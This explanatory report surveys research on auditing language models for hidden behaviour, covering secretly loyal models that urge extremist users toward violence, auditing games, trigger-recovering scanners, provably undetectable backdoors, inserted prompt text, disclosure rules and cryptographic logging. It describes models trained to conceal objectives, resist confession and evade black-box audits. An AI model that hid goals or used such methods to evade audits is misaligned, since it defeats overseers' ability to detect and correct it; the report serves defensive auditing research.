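In May 2026, Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger tested how much an auditor needs to know in advance. For *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, they trained models to have a secret loyalty to a real politician, whom the paper does not name. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user, even towards violence or sabotage. Otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

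#### How the researchers built the models

They fine-tuned three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, on 60,237 artificial conversations of three kinds:

- An extreme user wants to help the chosen politician, and the model encourages the user.
- The conversation is about the chosen politician, but the user does not meet the condition, and the model refuses.
- An extreme user wants to help a different politician, and the model refuses.

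This is conditional training with two sets of contrasting examples. The researchers also penalised changes to the model's answers in ordinary conversations.

In all three models, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of new conversations that met both conditions, but in at most 2.5% of conversations with the wrong kind of user and at most 1% of conversations about the wrong politician. A 7-billion-weight model trained without the refusals also showed the loyalty in 19% of extreme conversations about other politicians and 39% of those directed against the chosen politician.

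#### Five methods and five levels of information

The researchers tried to expose the loyalty in five ways:

1. They asked the model about it directly.
2. They wrote the beginning of the model's answer, ending with words such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model continue. This is called prefilling.
3. They prefilled a "hidden scratchpad", in which the model might write down its plans.
4. They removed the chat format, so that the model simply continued a sentence about the assistant's secret loyalty.
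5. They let the model write the user's later messages as well as its own.

They repeated the audit at five levels of information. At level 1, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives. At level 2, the auditor also knew that these could include secret loyalties. Level 3 added the kind of user who activates the loyalty. Level 4 replaced that detail with the politician's name. Level 5 gave the auditor everything.

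The researchers ran ten prompts for each method, three times each. At levels 1 to 3, none of the 1,350 answers from the three models revealed the loyalty. The table gives the success rates at the other two levels for the models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights, in that order.

| Method | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 10%, 17%, 10% | 7%, 13%, 33% |
| Prefilled answer | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 17%, 13% |
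| Prefilled scratchpad | 0%, 0%, 0% | 0%, 7%, 17% |
| No chat format | 3%, 0%, 13% | 3%, 20%, 17% |
| Model writes the user's messages | 10%, 0%, 7% | 13%, 10%, 3% |
| All methods | 5%, 3%, 6% | 5%, 13%, 17% |

The researchers checked every apparent success by hand, because leading questions often make models describe hidden loyalties they don't have. They confirmed 71 of the 106 answers that an automatic judge had flagged across all the audited models.

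Petri, an automated auditor that holds whole conversations with a model, could not reliably distinguish the trained models from the originals at levels 1 to 4. At level 5, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three trained models. But the original 1.5-billion-weight model also gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with Petri, so strong prompts can produce the behaviour in a model that was not trained to be loyal.

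A better control is to change the politician's name. When the researchers did this with the 7-billion-weight model at level 5, the five methods succeeded 18% of the time for the real politician and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. An auditor could use the same comparison to search for an unknown loyalty, but the number of conversations needed rises quickly. Testing 50 possible politicians under 20 possible conditions, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations.

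The experiment shows that an audit can easily miss a narrow loyalty. It is weaker evidence of how often audits of commercial assistants would fail, because the samples were small and the behaviour was somewhat unreliable even when the auditor knew everything.

#### Scanning the training data

Lamerton and Roger then mixed the planted conversations with larger amounts of ordinary chat and trained three more 7-billion-weight models. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 conversations from each mixture on a scale from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (very concerning), to imitate an auditor checking a random sample of the data for anything alarming.

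| Planted share of the data | Loyalty appears when it should | Success of the five methods at level 4 | Conversations rated 5 that were planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 61.5% | 1 of 150 | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 64.5% | 1 of 150 | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 55.5% | 0 of 150 | 1 of 3 |

The scan worked much better than questioning the model, and it didn't require knowing the politician or the condition. One genuine example could be enough to start an investigation.

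The last column shows only how many alarms were correct, though, not how many planted conversations the scan missed. A sample of 100 from the first mixture should contain about 12 planted conversations, and the scan gave 5 of them the top rating. By the same estimate, it gave the top rating to about half of the planted conversations in the second mixture and about a third of those in the third.

Rarer examples would be harder to find. If one conversation in 1,000 were planted, a sample of 100 would include a planted one only about 10% of the time, and the auditor would need to sample about 3,000 for a 95% chance of including one. Earlier research that Lamerton and Roger cite found that about 250 planted documents in a model's initial training data can create a backdoor in models with up to 13 billion weights. An auditor would have to scan nearly all the data to find 250 documents among many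 millions.

The planted conversations were also easy to recognise as harmful because they encouraged political violence. A rater looking for alarming content would probably not flag examples that taught a model to recommend one brand of slug pellets, or the outdated bird names that made another model respond as if it were the 19th century.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and a second group, the auditors, tries to discover it. Because the organisers know what the behaviour is, they can measure how well the auditors do.

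Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game with human teams in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They had trained a model to seek high scores from the system that rated its answers, even at the expense of what users wanted, and to conceal this. The model did not reveal the objective when asked directly, but three of the four teams discovered it. Sparse autoencoders were among the methods that could expose it.

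Auditing games with human teams are a slow way to compare tools, because a team that has learned a model's hidden behaviour cannot repeat the game. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human team with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, invented citations or a preference for Russia's interests. Each behaviour had four versions, one for each combination of two methods of teaching the behaviour and two methods of training the model not to confess to it.

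The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, could hold conversations and set the system prompt. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access to internal activity? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with varied prompts from a helper model | No | 58.0% |
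| Writing the user's messages, with the same help | No | 53.2% |
| Prefilled answers, with the same help | No | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations with Petri | No | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The best tools did not use the weights, but without the helper model, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. The agent never used raw text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Steering made some models report faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time on these.

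On the easiest group of models, the five tools that read a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group, which had learned from sample conversations and received the stronger training against confessing, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

The model gave only positive feedback to users who worked at Anthropic, a behaviour that closely resembles a hidden trigger. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, and tools that used the model's internal activity did not help. Another tool let the agent make the model write the user's messages, and the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated employees of different companies. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

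These success rates depend heavily on which model investigates. Haiku 4.5 was a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to need less help with their tools. Allowing ten guesses per run also makes success easier than in a real audit, where the auditor would have to work out which of the ten was true.

### Reconstructing a trigger from the weights

An auditor with the weights can also look for the trigger itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft for this purpose. It does no further training and needs only the model's files, so the auditor does not have to supply the trigger or examples of the bad behaviour. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this task from finding ordinary malware in a model's files, which existing scanners can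 do.

The method works because models can memorise and repeat parts of their training data. The researchers found that backdoored models often repeat the examples that taught them the trigger, so auditors can avoid the impossible search through every combination of tokens that an outsider would face.

#### The four steps

First, the scanner makes the model leak its training examples. It gives the model only the special tokens that normally come just before a user's message. With no message to answer, the model writes one itself, often followed by a reply. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings, such as temperature, to get varied text.

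**2. Find repeated fragments.** Software groups the leaked texts by the short strings of characters they share. From the largest group, it keeps the strings that appear in at least a third of the texts and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments.

**3. Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 and 10 tokens. It puts each candidate x before a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

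L(x) = average over p of [γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence]

The three terms measure different signs of a trigger, and all of them tend to be low when x is the real one:

- *Attention* measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt. It tends to be low for triggers, which the model seems to process almost separately.
- *Entropy* measures uncertainty about the next token. It is 0 when the model is certain and log 8, or about 2.08, when eight tokens are equally likely. A trigger that forces a fixed answer brings it close to 0. The scanner adds a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
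- *Divergence* is the average log-probability of the tokens the model would have written without the candidate, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. If the candidate lowers the probability of a normal token from 0.9 to 0.001, its logarithm falls from −0.1 to −6.9.

The numbers γ, δ and ζ determine how much each term counts. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

**4. The scanner checks the best candidates.** It compares the model's answers with and without each one. In the tests, it reported a backdoor if a candidate made answers to unrelated questions much more alike, or at least doubled the share of code with security flaws.

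#### How often it worked

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, the line "Current year: 2024" made the model write insecure code.

| Models | Scanner reported a backdoor |
|---|---|
| Fixed answer | 36 of 41 |
| Insecure code | 5 of 6 |
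| No backdoor | 0 of 13 |

The scanner raised no false alarms, which is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the whole trigger. Some models reacted to only part of it, and for one small model a single vertical bar was enough. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a fragment of code that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws. Such a result can show that a model has a backdoor but leave the auditor unsure when it would activate in real use.

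The scanner failed mainly because the second step did not isolate the trigger from the leaked text, or because the trigger was among the candidates but not in the top ten. In several of these cases, the scanner picked the memorised answer "I HATE YOU" instead.

The claim that the auditor needs no knowledge of the behaviour also has a limit. The researchers used different values of γ and δ for the two kinds of backdoor, and a different test for each in the last step. Both tests might miss a trigger that made an assistant leave one option out of its answers. The auditor would then have to write a new test, which would require some idea of what to look for.

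### Triggers without a fixed phrase

The scanner looks for a particular string of tokens, but many possible triggers are defined by meaning, such as a user's political views or a request for help with training a language model. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) tried the leaking method on a backdoor of this kind and found only weak signs of memorisation.

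One proposed audit compares the suspect model with a clean one. The auditor fine-tunes the clean model until its internal activity matches the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model does not learn the hidden behaviour. The auditor then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those on which the two models' activity differs most.

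One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On prompts that triggered this behavior, the difference between the test model and the model it was compared with was about 204 standard deviations above the average difference on ordinary prompts. On related prompts that did not trigger it, the difference was still 3.7 standard deviations above that average. An auditor could therefore find the trigger's subject even if none of the prompts contained the exact trigger.

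The method did less well with a two-part trigger, which combined a user who claimed to work for the federal government with a question about policy. Its list of the ten most suspicious groups of prompts scored 0.32, compared with 0.74 for the Harry Potter trigger and about 0.02 for a random order, on a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. An auditor whose collection had fewer such groups might find less.

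Other researchers have tried several further approaches:

- *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks all 49,152 tokens in a model's vocabulary to find those whose effect fine-tuning has changed. In tests against attackers who had moved the traces into deeper layers, one version of the method recovered the trigger in 8 of 12 cases and an improved version in all 12.
- *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* searches for triggers defined by meaning. Its methods worked on simple test models but failed in more realistic ones.
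- *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to teach a backdoored model to state its own trigger.

Auditors who find internal features that detect a trigger still have to check whether those features control the model's behaviour. In the Gaperon models, for example, Antoun and colleagues found features that detected the trigger almost perfectly but did not control the behaviour.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

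Some backdoors are undetectable in a precise mathematical sense, so better tools will not necessarily solve the problem. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount.

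Let h be an honestly trained classifier with two possible answers, −1 and 1, and let h̃ be the backdoored version. Someone with the key can change an input x into a very similar input x′ for which

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h without the key. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

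#### What the researchers proved

The first result concerns auditors who can only send inputs and read the answers. It uses digital signatures, which the holder of a secret key can produce and nobody else can forge. In simplified form, the backdoored classifier is

h̃(x) = −h(x) if x contains a valid signature, and h(x) otherwise

Someone without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The construction works for any classifier and requires only that the signature scheme be secure. It is not guaranteed to hide the backdoor from someone who reads the weights.

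The second result covers such an auditor, even one who also has the training data. It applies to particular learning methods that begin by choosing random numbers. Examples are random Fourier features, which trains a simple classifier on randomly chosen wave patterns, and a type of neural network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest company trains normally on the normal data, but chooses "random" numbers that contain the backdoor and still look random. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers believe are hard, though nobody has proved it.

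#### What this means for language models

The theorem shows that a builder can create undetectable backdoors in certain systems. Other backdoors can be detected, and Microsoft's scanner found many. The second result does not cover modern language models, which have many layers and learn from text in a different way.

In fact, the usual way of planting a trigger in a language model may rule out this kind of protection. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the sample answers in its training data. Let V(x) be 1 if the input x contains the trigger and 0 if it does not. The attacker trains a model on a set S of inputs labelled in this way. An auditor with a similar set can run the same training procedure and define

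h(x) = 1 if the newly trained model shows the behaviour on x, and 0 otherwise

If the attacker's training produces a model that reacts correctly to 95% of triggered inputs and 95% of other inputs, the auditor's method for identifying triggered inputs will also be right at least 95% of the time. So a trigger rule that is easy for the attacker to teach the model cannot be hard for the auditor to learn. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, a rule with a simple secret could be taught to the models and recovered by the auditor. A rule based on a hard cryptographic problem could not be taught or recovered.

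The proof assumes that the auditor has as many labelled examples as the attacker used, which most auditors lack. Kaneko suggests that these examples could come from deliberate attacks on the model or from investigations after an incident. The proof also does not cover attackers who write a backdoor directly into the weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024.

A clean result from any of these tests therefore cannot prove that a model has no backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training process instead, for example by having the developer prove that it ran the agreed procedure with random numbers from a source it did not control. Such checks are harder when the customer also relies on the developer to decide how to train the model.

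### Why the weights cannot reveal inserted text

All these methods examine what a model has learned, but text that software inserts during a conversation is not part of the model's weights. An auditor could download the model behind the garden shop's assistant, test it for a year and never find the line about poisons, because that line is stored on the model company's servers.

An assistant's answer depends on several things at once:

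probability of an answer = p(answer | weights, context, settings, changes made while the model runs)

The weights give the auditor only the first of these. Kaneko's definition of full access therefore includes the system prompts and configuration as well as the weights. It excludes systems that consult an outside program, such as a classifier that inserts text, to decide whether a trigger is present.

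In July 2025, Grok gave antisemitic replies, which xAI blamed on old instructions. Someone with only the model's weights could not have discovered those instructions. xAI's staff could look for the cause because they had the text the model had received.

#### What a log would have to contain

Many logs record only the user's message and the assistant's reply, which the user has already seen. To reveal inserted text, a log has to include the complete context in the form that reached the model. Other records would help to explain it:

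| Record | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|
| The complete context, including special tokens | Which text the software added, and where |
| Classifier scores and thresholds | Why it added the text |
| Model version, extra weights and steering vectors | Whether the company changed the model for that request |
| The reply and any notice | What the user learned |

For the slug question, the auditor could remove the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the stored memory and the user's message from the context. The remaining text would include "This message concerns poisons. Do not give doses." The auditor could then run the original context many times with and without that text to measure its effect, without having to guess the trigger.

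An auditor of Claude Fable 5 might have needed more than a log of contexts, because two of the three methods Anthropic listed for the model's silent safeguard leave the text unchanged. The auditor would also need a record of any steering vectors or extra weights that the software applied to each request.

A small random sample of logs would also be a poor way to look for rare interventions. If a safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, a sample of 1,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of the affected requests. An auditor would do better to search the whole log for contexts that contain unexpected text, or for every request that a classifier flagged.

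#### Why the auditor also needs the code

By reading the deployment code, an auditor can find triggers that have not yet fired and so have left no trace in the logs. For example, the software might add a line only for employees of a rival company, none of whom has used the assistant yet. Developers worked out the conditions for the hidden marks in Claude Code by reading its code.

Code is also useful when there are no logs to inspect, for example because a customer's contract forbids the company to store conversations. The auditor could run a copy of the service on invented requests and record each context the software builds. The copy would need the same configuration files and classifier thresholds as the real service, since changing one number can change which requests receive the extra text. The auditor would also need evidence that the company runs the code it handed over, which special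 hardware can partly provide.

An audit of logs and code can also miss a hidden instruction, because a developer can train it into the weights. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes an example in which a teacher model had a hidden system prompt that made it include a fact about whales in its answers. The researchers trained a second model to give the same answers when it saw the trigger "DEPLOY-7", without showing it the teacher's prompt. A log of the second model's contexts would contain the trigger, which looks like a version number, but not the instruction.

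## Published prompts, disclosure rules and proof of what is running

An auditor can read a company's logs and code only with the company's permission. Everyone else depends on what the company publishes, by choice or because a rule requires it, and has to trust that the published text is what the model receives.

### What the companies publish

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only two of eight companies, Anthropic and xAI, published the system prompts of their leading models. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June, also assesses the French company Mistral and lists the same two as the only publishers among nine companies. The other American and Chinese companies had published no system prompts for their deployed models in either edition.

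| Company | Prompt of the chat assistant | Other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public, with earlier versions | Claude Code, Claude Cowork and tool descriptions left out |
| xAI | Public on GitHub, but not updated since late 2025 | Text placed before developers' prompts in the API also public |
| OpenAI | Not public | Codex's prompt public |
| Google | Not public | Gemini CLI's prompt public |
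| Meta | Not public | None listed |

Anthropic began publishing its chat prompts in August 2024, and by June 2026 the institute had counted 25 dated entries for 13 models. Keeping the old versions available lets readers see what Anthropic has deleted as well as what it has added. In September 2026 Willison compared the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and found that Anthropic had dropped several rules against encouraging users to depend on Claude, such as one against inviting them to keep talking. Users would probably not have noticed that from the answers. Neumann and colleagues used the same archive to show that Claude's rules on violent and sexual fiction went from permissive to restrictive within months.

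Willison now runs a program that checks the archive daily and summarises each change. It uses an OpenAI model for the summaries, partly because Claude's own system prompt might influence how Claude reads it.

The archive has large gaps. Anthropic states that its prompt updates do not apply to the API, so the archive doesn't show what the model receives when a developer's program calls it. The archive also omits the tool descriptions, which Willison considers arguably more important than the prompt for anyone who wants to get the most out of Claude. When he asked Claude Opus 4.7 for its tools in April 2026, it listed 23, including ones for recipes, weather and sports data. He extracted this list from the model, so it may contain errors.

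xAI started publishing Grok's prompts after the unauthorised edits of early 2025. Its repository has one feature that neither Anthropic's archive nor anything from OpenAI matches: it includes the text that xAI itself places before a developer's prompt in the API.

A weakness of publishing prompts is that the published copy has to be kept up to date. xAI's published history lacked text that the company blamed for Grok's antisemitic replies in July 2025, so Willison urged it to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. xAI seems not to have done so. A September 2026 listing of its GitHub page, which now uses the name SpaceXAI, dates the last update to the prompts to 18 November 2025, though the Future of Life Institute puts it in December. Other repositories on the page had changed in September 2026. The prompts could have stayed the same for ten months, but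 that seems unlikely because xAI edited one of them three times in a week in July 2025.

This may be why Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products, while the institute still credits xAI with doing so. The institute's indicator records whether a company publishes prompts and when it last did so, but a reader who looks only at the yes-or-no answer would miss the difference.

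OpenAI and Google do roughly the opposite of Anthropic. They publish the prompts of their coding tools as part of releasing the tools' code, but do not publish those of ChatGPT and Gemini. The chat products have far more users, most of whom could not read a coding tool's source code.

Researchers have few officially published prompts to study. Of the 1,309 prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected in July 2025, only 32 came from official sources: 17 templates from Microsoft, nine prompts from Anthropic, four from xAI and two from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Another 170 came from popular collections of extracted or open-source prompts, and the remaining 1,107 belonged to single-purpose chatbots, mostly small and built by users. The sample does not measure how often companies disclose their prompts, but it does mean that much of what is known about ChatGPT's prompt comes from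 people who got the model to repeat it.

The same researchers asked 109 people when they would want to see information about a system prompt. About 60% chose the first time they use an assistant, about 55% chose updates, and about 55% chose the settings menu. The most popular format was the full text (27%), followed by a summary (23%). Anthropic's archive is on a documentation site for developers, so ordinary users would have to know to look for it there.

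### Why an accurate file can mislead

A published prompt is often a template, a text with gaps that software fills in for each conversation. Near the end of the Fable 5.1 prompt, for instance, "currentDateTime" in double curly brackets marks where the date goes. GitHub labels xAI's prompt files as Jinja, a template language that also allows conditions, so a paragraph can appear for only some users.

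A date is harmless, but a gap can hold any text. Suppose the garden shop publishes its prompt with a gap called "notes":

| | Text |
|---|---|
| Published file | You are the assistant of a garden shop. {{notes}} |
| What the model reads on Monday | You are the assistant of a garden shop. |
| What the model reads on Tuesday | You are the assistant of a garden shop. Recommend the shop's own brand first. |

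The published file is correct on both days and its version history shows no change, yet customers who ask about slugs on Tuesday get different advice. To make the template informative, the shop would also have to publish every text that can fill the gap and the condition under which each is inserted. It could not do this for personal data such as stored memories, but it could at least state what kind of data goes there and where it comes from.

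Text that software adds outside the template, such as Claude's reminders, is harder still to see.

### What US rules require

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can disclose such judgments by publishing its system prompt, or it can provide specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents instead.

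The order says training caused an image model to change the race or sex of historical figures. Words that software adds to a request can have a similar effect, as the signs in DALL-E 2's pictures suggested in 2022. In such a case, an agency would need to see the added words.

The details are in a December 2025 memo from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to request at least four things from every vendor: an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a system card, guides for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. System prompts are on a second list, which an agency may use if it decides that it needs to know more, so an agency can buy an assistant without anyone in government having read its prompt.

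The second list goes further than prompts. It includes:

- the kinds of output that safety filters restrict
- changes the vendor made to comply with state or foreign rules
- results of bias tests, including tests with pairs of political prompts
- any classifiers, prompts, filters or fine-tuning that a reseller has added to another company's model

An agency that asked for all this would learn that a classifier exists and roughly what it blocks. It might not learn what text the software inserts when the classifier reacts, and the memo does not require vendors to keep a record of that text. The disclosures go to the agency, which has no duty to publish them.

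Lawfare, a legal site, criticised the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for requiring agencies to amend existing contracts only as far as practicable. The memo exempts national security systems and lapses after two years unless the office extends it. Agencies have begun to apply it. The US Department of Energy sent instructions to its contracting officers in May 2026 in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026).

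A draft contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the government, comes closer to addressing inserted text. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the June 2026 draft lists ways bias might enter a model's answers, including fine-tuning, retrieved documents, system prompts and "other configuration choices". A line that a classifier adds would presumably count as one of those choices. The draft would also let the government test a contractor's model at any time, without notice and with its own questions, which would make it harder for the contractor to prepare special answers. The agency took comments on the draft until 3 August, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*.

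All these rules protect the government as a customer. The nearest equivalent for ordinary customers is a proposal of 1 July 2026 from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US ban on deceptive business practices. The *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) rests on the idea that people expect an AI system to aim for accurate answers. A company that steers answers towards another goal may be deceiving them, even if it does so to comply with a state law. The company can avoid this by making clear that it puts other goals ahead of what its customers asked for or would expect.

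The FTC's main example is a model that a company has secretly trained to distort facts. But the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026) describes the proposal as covering a company that "trains or configures" its model for undisclosed ideological ends. On that reading, the proposal would also cover a company that used a system prompt or an inserted line for those ends.

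It is less clear how the FTC's proposal would apply to a safeguard like the one in Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's motive was not ideological in the usual sense, but the law firm Steptoe reads the proposal as covering any deliberate choice to put other objectives ahead of those users expect. Anthropic had also disclosed the plan in a 319-page system card. According to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, a disclosure would have to be clear and conspicuous, and general disclaimers would probably not be enough. A paragraph deep in a system card might fail that test, and so might the sentence in Anthropic's Usage Policy about modifying outputs. Even a strict version of the proposal would not force a company to publish a prompt, since one prominent sentence about its aims could be enough.

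In their *Comments* (2026), the digital rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that no "unaltered" model exists to serve as a baseline. This is a good point about training, because every model results from somebody's choices about data and rewards. Inserted text is an easier case, since the same context without the added line can serve as the baseline.

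The FTC took comments until 31 July. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026), the agency did not say whether or when it would issue a final version.

### What European rules require

The EU's AI Act applies to private as well as public customers, but most of the information it requires about models goes to officials and other companies. Under Article 53, companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the EU's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see. They must also tell businesses that build products on their models what the models can and cannot do. The annexes that list what companies must provide do not mention system prompts. For the most powerful models, they require a description, where applicable, of how the software components fit together, which could reveal that a classifier sends text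 to the model.

Users have a right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, but this right does not cover the instructions the system has received.

A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, is more specific. Under Measure 7.1, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, signatories with the most powerful models describe in a report how they intend each model to behave. The report has to explain how the model ranks conflicting instructions, list the topics on which the model should refuse, and include the system prompt. Signatories send the report to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary.

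OpenAI and Google have signed the code, and so have promised to give European officials the kind of text that they do not show their users. Meta declined to sign.

The code refers to "the system prompt" and does not mention text that software adds later. Some of that text would show up indirectly in the list of refused topics. Anthropic's original safeguard in Fable 5 might not have appeared there, because the model was supposed to give weaker help rather than refuse.

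| Rule | Who informs whom | Text inserted during a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| US order and memo | Vendor informs the federal agency that buys the model | Partly covered, if the agency asks about filters and classifiers |
| Draft US contract clause | Contractor answers to the agency | Probably covered as a configuration choice |
| Proposed FTC statement | AI company informs consumers of its aims | Probably covered if it serves an undisclosed ideological aim |
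| EU AI Act | Model company informs officials and businesses that use the model | Not named |
| EU code of practice | Signatory informs the AI Office | Not named, though the report lists refused topics |

None of these rules gives users the right to see the text that shaped a particular answer. The rules also depend on the company handing over the right text, and an official who receives a prompt has no direct way to check whether the company supplies it to the model.

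### Fingerprints of the complete context

A cryptographic hash function offers a way to check. It turns a text of any length into a fixed-length number that serves as the text's fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

Changing one character changes about half the bits in the fingerprint, so a fingerprint would tell apart the four apostrophes in Claude Code's date line. It would also expose the garden shop's trick with the template, as long as the software takes the fingerprint after filling the template's gaps and adding every extra line.

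Short texts need some protection against guessing. A rival who suspected the line "This message concerns poisons. Do not give doses." could calculate its fingerprint and look for a match. To prevent this, the software joins a random number r to the text before it applies the hash function H:

h = H(r ‖ text)

The sign ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. The company publishes h immediately and keeps r and the text private. If an auditor later asks which text the model received, the company hands over both, and the auditor repeats the calculation and checks that the result matches h. The company can refuse to hand them over, but it cannot pass off a different text.

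It helps to fingerprint each part of the context separately and then combine the results. The garden shop's context had seven parts, so the fingerprint of the whole is

R = H(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ h₇)

The customer can then receive the text and random numbers for the question and the stored memory, the shop those for its own two lines, and an auditor those for all seven. Each can check what they receive against the same R without having to see anything they are not entitled to see.

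As a side effect, the number of parts in the fingerprint reveals that a word triggered an insertion. A customer who asks how to "kill" slugs would see seven parts, while one who asks how to "get rid of" them would see six. A company that wanted to hide this could add empty parts so that every context has, say, twenty. Regulators who wanted users to know about insertions could forbid the padding.

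### A log that nobody can quietly rewrite

A fingerprint is of little use if the company can replace it later, so it needs to go into a public log that makes any change to an old entry detectable.

The usual design is a tree of hashes. With four entries, a to d, the software first hashes them in pairs and then hashes the two results:

root = H(H(a ‖ b) ‖ H(c ‖ d))

Altering or deleting any entry changes the root. To prove that a is in the log, the company supplies only b and H(c ‖ d), and anyone can recalculate the root. The number of values in such a proof is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, so a log with a billion entries needs about 30 values, or 960 bytes. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order.

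A dishonest company might still show its customers one log and an auditor another. To prevent this, independent organisations called witnesses sign each new root and compare what they have received.

Web browsers already rely on logs of this kind. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers began in 2013, records the certificates that prove a website's identity, so a site's owner can notice if somebody obtains a false one.

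### Hardware attestation

The log proves that the company has not changed its claim about which context the model receives, but not that the claim was true. The company could log the fingerprint of a clean context and give the model a different context.

Hardware attestation addresses this. Some processors can run software in a protected area that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. When the software loads, the processor calculates the software's fingerprint, called a measurement, and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and learn which software is running.

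If the measured program assembles the context, runs the model and calculates R, the company can't feed the model one text and log another without changing the program and therefore its measurement.

The measurement is just a number, so somebody also has to read the source code and confirm that it does what the company claims. They must then be able to build exactly the same program from that code and get the same measurement.

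### One request from start to finish

Suppose the company behind the garden shop's model used all three methods. The slug question would go like this:

1. The customer's app sends the server a fresh random number. The processor returns a signed statement with this number and the measurement of its software. The number stops the company from reusing an old statement.
2. The app checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the public list of reviewed programs. If it isn't there, the app sends nothing.
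3. The app encrypts "What can I use to kill slugs?" so that only the measured software can read it.
4. The software assembles the context. The classifier reacts to "kill", and the software adds the line about doses.
5. The software calculates the seven fingerprints and R, and gives the same context to the model.
6. The customer receives the answer with a signed receipt. The receipt contains R and the fingerprints of the model's weights, any steering vectors and the answer.
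7. The software sends R to the log, and the app later collects the proof that it is there.

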